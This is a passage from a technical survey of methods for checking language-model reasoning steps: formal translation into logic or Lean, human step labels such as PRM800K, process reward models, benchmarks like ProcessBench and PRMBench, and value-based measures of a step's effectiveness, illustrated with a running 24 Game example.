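This kind of replay requires a fixed format with a known meaning. For ordinary prose, researchers have tried translating each step into a formal language and checking the translation. In *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025), a language model translates each step into first-order logic, which can express relations between objects and claims about all or some of them. A program called a solver then checks whether the resulting formula follows from everything established so far.

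A step passes if it follows from what is already established. If it neither follows from nor conflicts with what is established, the language model looks for a missing premise in the source text or in common knowledge, and the solver checks the step again. A step that still doesn't follow is labeled "ungrounded". A step that conflicts with what is established is a "contradiction", and one that the model can't translate into the formal language is "untranslatable". The checker doesn't add a contradictory step to its premises, because any later step would then follow from them.

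Feng and colleagues give the example of determining whether Charlie, who was born in 2005 and lives with a parent, qualifies for a benefit in 2023. One step is that Charlie is at most 18. This doesn't follow from the birth year alone, so the model adds the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year. A later step applies the source document's rule for children under 21 who live with a parent, and the conclusion then follows.

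Feng and colleagues add that the checker would report "at most 15" as a contradiction. But by their own definitions that step is ungrounded, because an upper limit of 18 doesn't rule out an age of 15. To find a contradiction, the checker would also need a premise that sets a lower limit on Charlie's age.

They tested the method on traces by Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

| Dataset | Traces that pass | Traces that pass without supplied premises | Right answers among passing traces | Right answers overall |
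|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter (rule puzzles) | 45.2% | 3.3% | 94.1% | 75.8% |
| BioASQ (biomedical questions) | 25.3% | 2.9% | 84.3% | 81.4% |
| SARA (tax law) | 15.2% | 0.6% | 87.0% | 80.0% |

Traces that pass are more often right, but many traces with right answers fail, including most of those on BioASQ and SARA. A failure is weak evidence against a trace because it may reflect a bad step, a missing premise or a bad translation. Pass rates are low without supplied premises, which shows how much ordinary reasoning leaves unwritten. The language model that supplies premises can make them up, so Feng and colleagues have a judge review them. The judge accepted 83.9% to 93.0% of the common-knowledge premises, depending on the dataset.

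Mathematics suits this approach better because it already has proof assistants, which are programs that check proofs written in a formal language. Most of these studies use Lean. *Safe* (2025) translates each step of a solution into a Lean statement and has an automated prover try to prove it. There are four possible outcomes: the step needs no check (for instance, because it only repeats something), the translation fails, the proof succeeds, or the proof fails. A failed proof doesn't show that the step is false, since the prover may have missed a valid proof. *StepProof* (Hu, Grechuk and Zhou, 2025) checks proofs sentence by sentence and reports better results after small manual changes to the wording, so the verdict depends partly on how a proof is written.

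The model can also write the formal steps itself. In *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026), it first reasons freely and then lists its inferences. Each entry gives the premises, the rule applied and the conclusion as a formula, so no second model is needed to interpret sentences. But the check covers only this list and may miss other steps in the free reasoning.

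### Errors that translation adds

A solver or proof assistant checks only the formula it receives, so a mistranslation can reverse the result. Cornish and colleagues distinguish three kinds of error: error induction, which turns a valid step into a false formal statement; silent correction, which turns an invalid step into a true formal statement; and semantic drift, which changes the meaning without either effect. For example, translating "13 − 9 = 5" in the variant trace as 13 − 9 = 4 would be a silent correction, and Lean would accept the step.

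To test whether translation systems correct or introduce errors, Cornish and colleagues took 12,784 steps from mathematical solutions that people had marked as free of errors. They had GPT-5.2 alter each step to make it false, then had eight systems translate both versions into Lean. An automated prover tried to prove each translation or its negation. If the prover proved the translation of an altered step, the translation system had probably corrected the error. If it disproved the translation of an original step, the system had probably introduced one. The method can't detect semantic drift, so a good score doesn't show that a system translates accurately.

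All four systems trained specially for translation often corrected false steps. Goedel, which handled valid steps best, corrected the most false ones on the three harder datasets. The four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did so less often. Cornish and colleagues suggest that training on correct Lean proofs teaches the specialised systems to produce provable statements. This is useful for proving theorems, but it hides the errors that a check is meant to find.

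Such a correction can be hard to spot. One altered step had 3^x = 5 among its premises, and a translator declared x a natural number instead of a real one. No natural number satisfies that equation, so the premises contradicted each other, and any conclusion, including the step's false one, followed from them.

Gui, Yang and Shi (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, found a similar tendency in translations of whole proofs. When they made a single change to a proof, such as replacing "2x = 14" with "2x = 16", the seven models they tested often restored the original. In other proofs they deleted the reason for a step but kept its conclusion. By their standard, an accurate translation leaves that gap open, so they counted it as a failure if the model supplied its own proof. VeriCoT, by contrast, fills gaps deliberately, which is defensible because it lists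 the premises it adds and a reader can reject them.

Lean can accept a translation as well formed even if it changes the meaning of the original statement. In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), the main system produced well-formed Lean for 87.2% of 227 university-level statements, but two language model judges agreed that the meaning was preserved for only 57.7%. Human reviewers confirmed that translation errors accounted for 23.8 of the 29.5 percentage points between these figures. The rest came from the judges' mistakes, which matter more as translators improve. For two of the models in the study, a review by other language models attributed only 4 of 54 rejections to translation errors.

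Having one model both translate a problem into formal language and prove it doesn't seem to lead the model to distort the translation to make the proof easier. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) looked for this behavior across 303 logic problems and found no systematic pattern. Inaccurate translations still occurred when the two tasks were split, but at a different stage. To catch such errors, *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) combines several checks. One model compares the Lean statement with the original, and another translates the Lean back into English without seeing the comments. Further checks test the Lean statement numerically and look for statements that are true only because their premises are impossible. Any substantive mismatch blocks automatic acceptance.

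### Checking robot plans during generation

A validator can also run before the model has finished reasoning. *SafeInferCom* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) does this for planning problems like those robots face. When the model writes a word such as "wait" or "alternatively", a program pauses the model and saves its state. In a separate branch, the same model writes out the actions that its reasoning so far implies, and VAL checks them. The program then discards the branch and resumes the original reasoning.

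VAL returns one of three results: the plan breaks a rule, follows the rules but doesn't reach the goal, or follows the rules and reaches the goal. The second result separates validity from effectiveness, since a plan can consist entirely of permitted actions and still not reach the goal.

This method can also introduce translation errors, because a model asked to write out a partial plan may improve it. The model that produced the reasoning extracted its plan correctly at 87.5% of 128 points, judged against human readings. GPT-4o, given the same text, was correct at 62.5% of them and often added actions to complete the plan.

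The checks showed that models sometimes discard valid plans. On Miconic, a domain about moving passengers by lift, the largest model failed 32 of 100 problems, and in 27 of those failures it had already produced a valid plan. Xu and colleagues then let the program intervene by stopping at the first valid plan and reporting violations to the model. Across five domains, this raised the largest model's success rate from 82.8% to 93.2%. Stopping at valid plans alone raised it to 88.6%, so both parts helped.

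### Validity and faithfulness

A valid trace need not show how the model arrived at its answer. Nwadike and colleagues call a trace valid when each step is correct under the rules of the domain and the steps are consistent with one another and with the conclusion. They call it faithful when it reflects the intermediate information that the model relied on. (Researchers who study translation also use "faithful" for an accurate translation, which is a separate matter.)

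Validity and faithfulness can occur separately. A model that had memorized (13 − 9) × (10 − 4) from its training data could write three correct steps that played no part in finding the answer, making the trace valid but unfaithful. A model that got 5 for 13 − 9 and then used the 5 would write a faithful but invalid trace. In the variant, the model writes 5 but continues with 4, so it probably didn't rely on the 5.

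A validator can't tell these cases apart, because it reads only the text. Nwadike and colleagues propose changing a step that should affect the solution and checking whether the answer changes as expected. They consider validity better evidence that a model can reason, and faithfulness better evidence of how it reached a particular answer.

### Tasks without a formal model

Mechanical checks need a formal description of the task, and errors or omissions in that description can make their verdicts wrong. If the rules given to a validator didn't require each number to be used exactly once, it would accept 10 + 10 + 4 as a solution to the running example. Xu and colleagues likewise make their guarantee conditional on the description. In their demonstration with a robot arm, a vision-language model turned a camera image into the initial state. If the model had recorded a block in the wrong place,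 VAL would have checked the plan against an incorrect initial state.

Many tasks have no adequate formal description. A list of preconditions cannot determine whether a step in a legal argument gives a precedent the right weight, or whether a plan for a difficult conversation is tactful. A translator can still produce a formula for such a step, but the disputed judgement then becomes one of the premises, which the solver does not check. Nwadike and colleagues recommend mechanical checks wherever possible. For other steps, they accept judging against written criteria, provided that researchers state the method's limits and treat the result as weaker evidence.

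## People and models as judges of steps

When no program can check a step, researchers ask people to judge it, train a model on people's judgements, or prompt a general language model to judge it. Most of these methods come from mathematics, where one dataset from 2023 set many of the conventions.

### PRM800K and its three labels

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, had people label solutions that a fine-tuned GPT-4 wrote to competition mathematics problems. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. The instructions defined three labels:

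- Neutral: the step is correct, reasonable and appropriate in context, and any calculation in it is easy to verify.
- Positive: the step meets the conditions for neutral and also makes progress towards the solution.
- Negative: any other step.

A positive label therefore requires both validity and effectiveness, and a negative one doesn't show what was wrong with the step. In the running 24 Game example, "13 − 9 = 5" is negative. "4 + 4 = 8", which is legal but can't lead to 24, is neutral, though a labeller who hasn't found the solution could easily mistake it for progress. Lightman and colleagues gave labellers the final answer but no reference solution, to avoid biasing them towards one route. Knowing the final answer wouldn't help labellers in the 24 Game, because it is always 24.

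To screen the labellers, the researchers wrote 30 test questions and marked the steps that could reasonably be called wrong. They admitted only people who agreed with these marks at least 75% of the time. They also mixed 10 to 20 such questions into each later round of labelling and removed people whose work had become too unreliable.

For most of the project, labellers saw solutions with wrong final answers that the best scoring model so far had rated highly. Such a solution must contain an error that the model missed, so labelling it is more informative. Only 13.2% of the solutions from this phase reached the correct answer, although 74.1% of the labelled steps were correct.

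### Why labelling stops at the first error

At first, labellers judged several candidates for each next step and could write their own step if all the candidates were bad. This was slow, and many solutions got stuck in long runs of neutral steps. In the main phase, labellers read finished solutions and stopped at the first negative step in each.

Lightman and colleagues give two reasons for stopping at the first mistake. It limits the labelers' work, because without an answer key they already have to look for the first mistake to decide whether a solution is correct. It also makes the comparison with final-answer labels fairer, because both kinds of label show that a wrong solution contains a mistake, and the step labels add only its location.

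Steps that come after an error are also hard to label, because a step can follow correctly from a false one. After the false step "13 − 9 = 5", for example, the step "5 + 4 = 9" is correct arithmetic on a wrong number. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by asking only for the first error.

Stopping labeling at the first error works well for solutions that go straight to an answer, but less well for search traces. In a search trace, a model may make a mistake and then backtrack to correct it, and the correction and everything after it go unlabeled.

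An earlier convention is even stricter. *AutoPRM* (2024) borrows the idea of a "significant error" from 2022 work, meaning a step that is incorrect or that makes the correct solution unreachable unless the solver revises that step. Steps before the first significant error count as correct, and later ones count as incorrect. By this rule, 4 + 4 = 8 is a significant error even though the game allows it, and the later moves 10 − 4 = 6 and 4 × 6 = 24 count as incorrect even though they win.

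### Training a process reward model and combining its scores

A process reward model learns to predict these labels. Lightman and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4 to label each step as positive, neutral or negative by outputting one extra token after it. Training raises the probability of the label that the person chose. The trained model processes a whole solution in one pass and estimates the probability that each step is correct.

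Comparing whole solutions requires a single score for each. There are three common ways to get one:

- The product of the step scores. If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier ones are, the product is the probability that the whole solution is correct.
- The minimum, which judges a solution by its weakest step.
- The score of the last step. This suits a model whose scores estimate the chance of final success, since the last estimate takes the whole trace into account.

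Suppose a model gives 0.95 to every sound step of the 24 Game trace and 0.2 to "13 − 9 = 5".

| Trace | Product | Minimum | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct solution, 3 steps | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Full search, 7 steps | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Full search with "13 − 9 = 5" | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.95 |

The product favours short traces. A sound trace of fifty steps would score 0.08, which is a serious drawback for reasoning models that write hundreds of steps. The minimum avoids this but can give a trace with one doubtful step the same score as a trace with ten. The last-step score misses the false equation here because the final line is correct.

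The choice between product and minimum made little difference in Lightman and colleagues' results. With neutral steps counted as positive, their model picked a correct solution from 1,860 per problem 78.2% of the time using the product and 77.6% using the minimum. Counting neutral steps as negative gave 77.4% and 77.8%. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) uses the product for models trained to classify steps as right or wrong, and the minimum for models that output real-valued scores. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) also uses the minimum.

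Step labels gave better results than answer labels. Choosing from 100 solutions to each question on recent science and mathematics exams, Lightman and colleagues' process reward model picked a correct one for 72.9% of the questions. A model trained only on whether final answers were right scored 63.8%, and taking the most common answer scored 61.3%. The two models' training sets differed in size and make-up, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. Step labels also gave better results in a smaller experiment that used the same solutions for both models, but a large process reward model supplied the labels instead of people.

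### ProcessBench and the first wrong step

Picking good solutions tests a judge only indirectly, since a model can pick the right solution without locating the errors in the others. Zheng and colleagues test directly whether a judge can locate errors. They give it a problem and a solution with numbered steps, and it must return the number of the first wrong step, or −1 if every step is sound. Twelve open-weight models wrote the 3,400 solutions, to problems ranging from grade-school to olympiad level. An error may be a miscalculation, an invalid deduction, a misunderstood concept, or a missing condition or justification.

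The score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, one on faulty solutions and one on sound ones. A judge that finds the exact first error in 60% of faulty solutions and accepts 90% of sound ones gets

2 × 0.60 × 0.90 / (0.60 + 0.90) = 0.72, or 72%.

The ordinary average would be 75%. The harmonic mean falls much further below the ordinary average when a judge is one-sided, and it is zero for a judge that approves everything. On one olympiad-level set, Qwen2.5-Math-72B accepted 97.3% of the sound solutions but found the first error in only 19.5% of the faulty ones. Its ordinary average is 58.4%, while its harmonic mean is 32.5%.

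Process reward models have improved a good deal on this test since 2024. In *GPRM*, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (November 2026) reported a score of 75.8 for a model that writes an analysis of each step before giving a verdict.

| Judge | How it works | ProcessBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | Process reward model, labels estimated from rollouts | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | Process reward model, human labels | 56.5 |
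| GPT-4o | Prompted general model | 61.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Prompted reasoning model | 71.5 |
| GPRM-14B | Process reward model that reasons first | 75.8 |
| o1-mini | Prompted reasoning model | 87.9 |

o1-mini, a general reasoning model from 2024, still has the highest score in the table, at 87.9. Zhang and colleagues did not compare their model with any newer general model, so the best judges of late 2026 could probably score well above that. Their model's gain over earlier process reward models is also small, since a 7-billion-parameter model from 2025 had already scored 74.3.

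Human labels still seem to matter for judging steps. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) found that a model trained with large-scale step supervision did best overall on ProcessBench, while one trained on automatically assigned pseudo-labels did very poorly.

### PRMBench and other successors

Unlike ProcessBench, *PRMBench* separates kinds of error. To build it, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite correct solutions from PRM800K to contain particular faults, such as a contradiction between steps, a missing condition or a subtly altered statement. Of its nine categories, one covers redundant steps, another circular reasoning, and a third contains only correct solutions, to test whether a judge accepts different routes to the same answer.

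The benchmark has 6,216 problems with 83,456 step labels. Volunteers checked a tenth of the problems and found the changes correct in over 92% of them. The faults are artificial, so a judge that spots them may still miss the mistakes models make on their own.

PRMBench tests judges on every step instead of only the first error. Its score is a weighted sum of two F1 values, one for recognising correct steps and one for recognising faulty ones. F1 here is the usual harmonic mean of precision and recall, unlike on ProcessBench, so scores on the two benchmarks aren't comparable. People scored 83.8, and the best models of early 2025 scored 68.8. Zhang and colleagues' model reached 74.6 in late 2026. The early models did worst on redundancy and circular reasoning, and many performed close to chance.

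Many judges were also biased towards calling steps correct. ReasonEval-7B, for example, accepted 95.5% of the correct steps but rejected only 21.2% of the faulty ones.

Song and colleagues also found that a good PRMBench score didn't predict how well a process reward model picks the best of eight solutions. Math-Shepherd had the lowest benchmark score of the seven models, 47.0, but picked solutions slightly better than the model with the highest score, 65.5. The researchers take this as a sign that process reward models fail to detect bad steps in solutions with right answers. The evidence is weak, because all seven models picked correct solutions between 72.7% and 75.1% of the time, and those differences may be too small to reveal a real relationship.

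Other benchmarks extend step labels to images and software. *MPBench* (2025) tests whether models can find the first error, and separately all errors, in problems that combine text and images. VisualProcessBench has 26,950 human labels on such problems. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) follows the usual practice of leaving out its neutral steps, so a detour like 4 + 4 = 8 might not count. For agents that operate a computer, *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) uses CUAStepBench, which has a human label for every step and covers 177 applications.

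### How the labelling rules treat the same steps

*VersaPRM* (2025), which covers many subjects besides mathematics, labels steps "good", "OK" or "bad". A "good" step is correct, easy to verify and sensible to try, even if it turns out to lead the wrong way. An "OK" step is correct but redundant or only slightly helpful. A "bad" step is incorrect or too hard to verify.

The table applies the definitions to three steps from the 24 Game example, each judged on its own.

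| Labelling rule | "13 − 9 = 5" | 4 + 4 = 8, first time | 4 + 4 = 8, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRM800K | Negative | Neutral | Neutral, or negative if unreasonable |
| "Significant error" | Error | Error | Error |
| ProcessBench | Error | Sound | Sound |
| PRMBench | Error | Error (redundant) | Error (redundant) |
| VersaPRM | Bad | Good | OK |

All five rules reject the false equation. They differ on the legal detour because they give different weight to effectiveness and necessity. PRMBench counts a step as redundant if removing it leaves the final solution path correct, so even the first attempt at 4 + 4 is redundant. Only VersaPRM clearly separates a reasonable attempt from a pointless repeat. A process reward model trained under one of these rules can therefore lose points on a benchmark that uses another, even if it has learned its training rule perfectly.

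### Whether a judge should see the later steps

A judge that sees the whole trace may be influenced by how it ends. A reader who knows that the version with "13 − 9 = 5" correctly ends in 24 may dismiss the false equation as a typo. Do, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this hindsight bias in *What Defines Good Reasoning in LLMs?* with CaSE, a method that shows the judge only the problem, the earlier steps and the step in question.

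The test of CaSE used 200 solutions to school and competition problems. Mathematics teachers had labelled each step for relevance (whether it addresses a necessary part of the problem) and coherence (whether it follows from the steps before it). The correctness labels came from earlier datasets. The table shows how well the judges agreed with the human labels on the competition problems, measured by macro-F1, the average of the F1 values for good and bad steps. In each pair, the first figure is for a judge that saw the whole trace and the second is for CaSE.

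| Judge | Relevance | Coherence | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.475 → 0.630 | 0.471 → 0.623 | 0.379 → 0.679 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.697 → 0.702 | 0.700 → 0.681 | 0.797 → 0.802 |
| GPT-4o | 0.704 → 0.711 | 0.695 → 0.696 | 0.798 → 0.820 |

CaSE helped the smallest model a great deal but the larger ones very little, and Qwen2.5-32B's agreement on coherence fell. Part of the small model's gain may be because judging one step at a time is simpler than assessing a full trace.

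Zhang and colleagues recommend the opposite. They give the judge model the later steps as well as its own verdicts on the earlier ones. The model checks whether a step agrees with what came before, whether later steps make reasonable use of it, whether it is correct in itself, and whether it still works toward solving the problem. In their analysis, adding the later steps cut the share of solutions where the judge misplaced the first error from 37.6% to 15.7%. They attribute the drop mainly to detours that look like mistakes until later steps use them.

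These results may be compatible. Zhang and colleagues trained their model to use later steps, whereas Do and colleagues only prompted general models, and the weakest of those was the most easily misled. The methods also suit different questions. Hiding the rest of the trace removes a distraction when a judge is checking whether 13 − 9 is 5, but the judge needs to see later steps to decide whether an odd-looking step was a useful detour.

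Looking ahead takes extra work when a judge guides a search that is still running. The later steps do not exist yet, so the system must complete each candidate solution before the judge can read them.

Long traces are difficult to judge with either method. According to *ReasoningFlow* (2025), process reward models often mistake planning and reflection for errors. Sentences such as "let me try another approach" make no claim that could be right or wrong. Lee and Hockenmaier note that existing step metrics weren't designed for traces with this structure.

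### Judging steps in plans

In formal planning domains, a program can compute the correct verdicts, so researchers can test judges without human labels. Kokel, Katz and colleagues (2024) did this for 13 domains, including Blocksworld, in *ACPBench*. They generated yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions of seven kinds, three of which roughly correspond to validity, effectiveness and necessity.

| Task | Question | Criterion | Example from the 24 Game |
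|---|---|---|---|
| Applicability | Do the action's preconditions hold in this state? | Validity | Can one add 4 and 4 in the state 4, 4, 10? (Yes) |
| Reachability | Can this fact become true from this state? | Effectiveness | Can one reach 24 from 8, 10? (No) |
| Justification | Can one remove this action and still have a plan? | Necessity | Can one remove 10 − 4 = 6 from the solution? (No) |

The match is only partial. Reachability concerns what is possible from a state, so it can be used to identify hopeless moves but not to rank promising ones. Justification applies to finished plans, so it doesn't capture the value of ruling out a dead end.

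The three questions also differ in difficulty. Deciding whether an action is applicable only requires checking its preconditions. Deciding reachability is PSPACE-hard in general, so no known method is fast on every problem. Finding every unnecessary action in a plan is NP-hard, but ACPBench covers only single actions and pairs of neighbouring actions, which are quick to check.

ACPBench mostly relies on shortcuts to find facts that are certainly unreachable. One is to assume that actions never delete anything. A fact that is unreachable even under this assumption is truly unreachable. But this shortcut would miss the dead end in the running example. If 8 and 10 stayed available after use, a solver could make 18, 2 and 6 from them and then add 18 and 6 to get 24. The unreachable cases in ACPBench may therefore be easier to spot than those a real search encounters.

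Of the 2024 models, GPT-4o answered 78.4% of the multiple-choice questions correctly and OpenAI's o1-preview answered 87.3%. On their hardest tasks, they scored 52.5% and 63.1% respectively. GPT-4o's hardest task was validating whole plans, which PlanBench also includes.

### The Agent Planning Benchmark

Agents that use software tools rarely have such a formal model, so benchmarks for them rely on a language model as judge. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) contains 4,209 cases from 22 domains. In the step-wise task, a model gets a partly finished trace, including what each tool returned, and must choose the next one to three actions. In the holistic task, it writes a complete plan before acting.

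The judge decides whether a plan is correct, grades it from 0 to 1 and assigns any of six error types, such as a broken constraint or a logic error. Logic errors include missing prerequisites, wrong ordering and circular reasoning. Departing from the reference solution isn't a logic error if the plan is feasible and respects the constraints. The grade doesn't measure distance from an optimal path, so a valid but roundabout step can pass.

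All twelve models did better one step at a time:

| Model | Correct next steps | Correct complete plans |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| GPT-5 | 77.4% | 74.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.3% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o | 57.6% | 19.5% |

The gap between next steps and complete plans remained when Sun and colleagues compared the two tasks on the same 300 cases. Most of GPT-4o's next steps were acceptable, but fewer than one in five of its complete plans were, so a high rate of good individual steps is weak evidence that a model can plan. Adding irrelevant tools cut GPT-5's correct complete plans from 77.3% to 55.4%, but its correct next steps only from 85.3% to 78.7%.

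Some cases have no solution, which tests whether a model detects that the goal cannot be reached. GPT-5 refused 80% of the tasks with contradictory constraints but only 40% of those with missing information. The models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier.

### How far judges agree

Even experts often disagree about where a solution first goes wrong. Zheng and colleagues had three annotators with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics look for the first error in each solution. If the three disagreed, the researchers added a fourth annotator and then a fifth, until three gave the same answer. They discarded about 30% of the solutions because no three of the five agreed.

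Annotators disagreed most where errors were hardest to find. The first three annotators agreed on 95.9% of the sound grade-school solutions that stayed in the benchmark, but on 47.8% of the faulty solutions to the hardest problems. ProcessBench contains the cases that people could settle, so a judge's score on it probably overstates how well the judge would do on disputed ones.

Outside mathematics, agreement depends heavily on the kind of step. *PRO-Step* (2026) scores systems that search for documents, reason about them and then answer. Its researchers labelled 50 traces by hand and agreed with the labelling model on 84% of the steps. They also compared that model's labels with a frontier model's, using kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.82 for answers, 0.52 for searches and 0.12 for reasoning steps. The two models thus barely agreed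 on whether a reasoning step added new useful information, which is a criterion close to effectiveness and necessity. However, reasoning steps made up only 10% of the audit.

A judge may also fail to assess each criterion separately. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (Pathak, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini to rate whole traces from 1 to 5 on faithfulness, coherence, utility and factuality. The correlations among the first three ratings were between 0.90 and 0.98. Good traces may tend to be good in every respect, or the judge may have based all three ratings on one overall impression. The judge was also given the correct answer, which could have influenced every rating.

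Ten people rated 500 samples to check this judge. Its ratings were within one point of theirs 78% of the time, but two raters choosing at random on a five-point scale would be that close 52% of the time. The correlation of 0.73 between its ratings and theirs is better evidence that it agreed with people. Over all traces, its scores barely correlated with those of a process reward model (0.15), but the correlation was 0.78 among the traces in which the model that wrote them was most confident.

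Some skill carries over from mathematics to agent traces. Zhang and colleagues tried their model on these traces without adapting it, and it found the earliest wrong step in 54% of cases, compared with 45% for a debugging method built on GPT-4.1 and 28% for GPT-4.1 with a plain prompt.

### Whether a judge must be able to solve the problem

Knowing how to solve a problem seems to help people find errors in a solution. ProcessBench's annotators only had to find errors, but when they weren't sure how to solve a problem, they hesitated, worked more slowly and produced worse labels. Zheng and colleagues therefore gave them reference solutions, which Lightman and colleagues had withheld from their own labellers to avoid bias. A reference may help labellers recognise errors they would otherwise miss, but it may also lead them to reject a correct approach that is unfamiliar.

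Models that solve problems well also tend to judge steps well, as the scores of o1-mini and QwQ suggest, but the two abilities don't always go together. Qwen2.5-Math-72B, which specialises in mathematics, scored 45.5 on ProcessBench, while the general model of the same size and family scored 61.2. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 19.9 when prompted to judge and 56.5 after training on PRM800K. That training taught it to label steps, so better problem solving is unlikely to explain the higher score.

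How much a judge needs to know also depends on the criterion. Anyone who can subtract can reject "13 − 9 = 5" without knowing how to make 24. To reject 4 + 4 = 8 as hopeless, a judge has to try every combination of 8 and 10. To decide whether 10 − 4 = 6 is necessary, it has to know whether 24 can be reached without that step. With two or three numbers left, these checks take a few seconds. In a problem with thousands of possible continuations, judging whether a step helps can be as hard as solving the problem.

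## Effectiveness: whether a step brings the goal nearer

Lu and colleagues' definition makes effectiveness a property of a whole trace, which either reaches a goal or doesn't. To decide whether a single step helps, one has to compare the situation before it with the situation after it. There are four common ways to do this:

- Viability: after the step, the solver can still reach a correct solution.
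- Distance: the step lowers the number of moves, or their total cost, that remains before a goal.
- Optimality: the step belongs to a cheapest plan from the current state.
- Value: the step makes a particular model more likely to finish with the right answer.

Viability is the weakest requirement, distance is stricter and optimality is stricter still. Value doesn't fit into this order because it depends on the model as well as the problem.

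### Viability, distance and optimal plans

In a small puzzle, a program can determine viability, distance and optimality by trying every continuation. Let d(s) be the smallest number of moves from state s to a goal, or infinity if no route exists. A state is viable when d(s) is finite. In the running 24 Game example, the state 4, 4, 10 has d = 2. The step 10 − 4 = 6 leads to 4, 6, where d = 1, while 4 + 4 = 8 leads to 8, 10, where d is infinite. Every solution from the original four numbers takes exactly three moves, so any move that keeps the state viable also shortens the distance and belongs to a shortest solution.

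Viability and distance can disagree when the solver can undo moves. From 8, 10 it can return to 4, 4, 10, then play 10 − 4 = 6 and 4 × 6 = 24, so d = 3. Every state the solver can reach, including 8, 10, is then viable, and 4 + 4 = 8 only raises the distance from 2 to 3. Viability is therefore a useful test only where some moves are irreversible. In Blocksworld, the hand can always put a block back, so viability never rules out a legal step.

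Distance and optimality differ only when moves have different weights, such as road lengths. Suppose a driver 10 km from a destination by the shortest route takes a 6 km road to a place 7 km from the destination. The driver is nearer, but the step isn't optimal because the trip is now 13 km. Optimality also doesn't depend on earlier steps. Step 6 of the running trace, 10 − 4 = 6, is optimal from 4, 4, 10 even though it follows several wasted moves.

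Li and colleagues, who reconstruct searches from ordinary prose, treat a change of direction as justified only if the abandoned branch is dead. Leaving a viable branch counts as underthinking. The trace is therefore right to go back from 8, 10, but it would be wrong to give up on 4, 4, 10 before trying 10 − 4. The same test identifies branches that are labelled hopeless but still contain a solution.

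### Value, Q-value and advantage

Few tasks allow an exhaustive check of this kind, so researchers often ask how frequently a model succeeds from a given point. Let s be a partial trace, a a possible next step, and π(a | s) the probability that the model π writes a after s. The value V^π(s) is the probability that π, continuing from s, ends with the right answer. The Q-value Q^π(s, a) is the same probability once a has been added to s. The two are related by

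V^π(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) · Q^π(s, a),

so the value is the average of the Q-values, weighted by how likely the model is to write each step. The advantage of a step is the change in value that it brings:

A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s).

The advantages of the steps a model might write next therefore average to zero. The advantages of the steps in a finished trace add up to 1 − V^π(s₀) if the answer is right and −V^π(s₀) if it is wrong, where s₀ is the starting point. An advantage can also serve as a measure of a step's influence, because it is the change in the model's chance of reaching the right answer once the step is written.

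The table applies these definitions to two imaginary models, one that never goes back and one that can. The counts are invented, and each is out of 50 rollouts.

| Point in the trace | Model that never goes back | Advantage | Model that can go back | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At 4, 4, 10 | 20 succeed (0.40) | | 45 succeed (0.90) | |
| After 10 − 4 = 6 | 48 succeed (0.96) | +0.56 | 49 succeed (0.98) | +0.08 |
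| After 4 + 4 = 8 | 0 succeed (0.00) | −0.40 | 44 succeed (0.88) | −0.02 |

The model that never goes back can only succeed from 4, 4, 10 by writing 10 − 4 = 6, so it must take that step about 42% of the time (0.40 / 0.96). If it writes 4 + 4 = 8, it cannot succeed. The other model nearly always goes back from this dead end, so the same step barely lowers its chance of success. The value of a step therefore depends on the model as well as the step.

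Zhou and Li (2026) observed this in a real model in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*. They trained a small model on Countdown by reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for right answers, and saved copies during training. They then gave each copy the same openings, such as "Let me try: 4 *", and counted how often it went on to complete a valid solution. An early copy did so 11.3% of the time and a late copy 21.2%.

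Without the supplied opening, the late copy produced these kinds of solutions only 1.8% of the time, because it seldom began that way. This matches the formula for V, in which a good step adds little if the model rarely writes it. A low value can therefore mean that a model rarely chooses the right step, even if it could often finish from there.

Value also depends on what the trace records besides the current numbers. After step 4 of the running example, the numbers are 4, 4, 10 again, but the trace now records that 4 + 4 = 8 fails. A model that uses this record is more likely to try 10 − 4 next, so a detour can raise the value.

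Some researchers use "value" to mean viability. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) defines value with a maximum over next steps instead of an average, so the value is 1 if any continuation leads to a correct solution with valid reasoning, however unlikely the model is to write that continuation.

### Estimating value with rollouts

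Computing a step's value exactly under a language model would require adding up the probabilities of every possible continuation that ends with the right answer. Researchers instead sample N continuations, called rollouts, and count the number K that end with the right answer. The soft estimate of the value is K/N, and the hard estimate is 1 if at least one rollout succeeds and 0 otherwise.

In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) used this method to train a process reward model without human labels. They defined a step's quality as its potential to lead to the correct answer, and had a 7-billion-parameter model complete each partial solution eight times. This gave them labels for about 440,000 solutions to school and competition problems.

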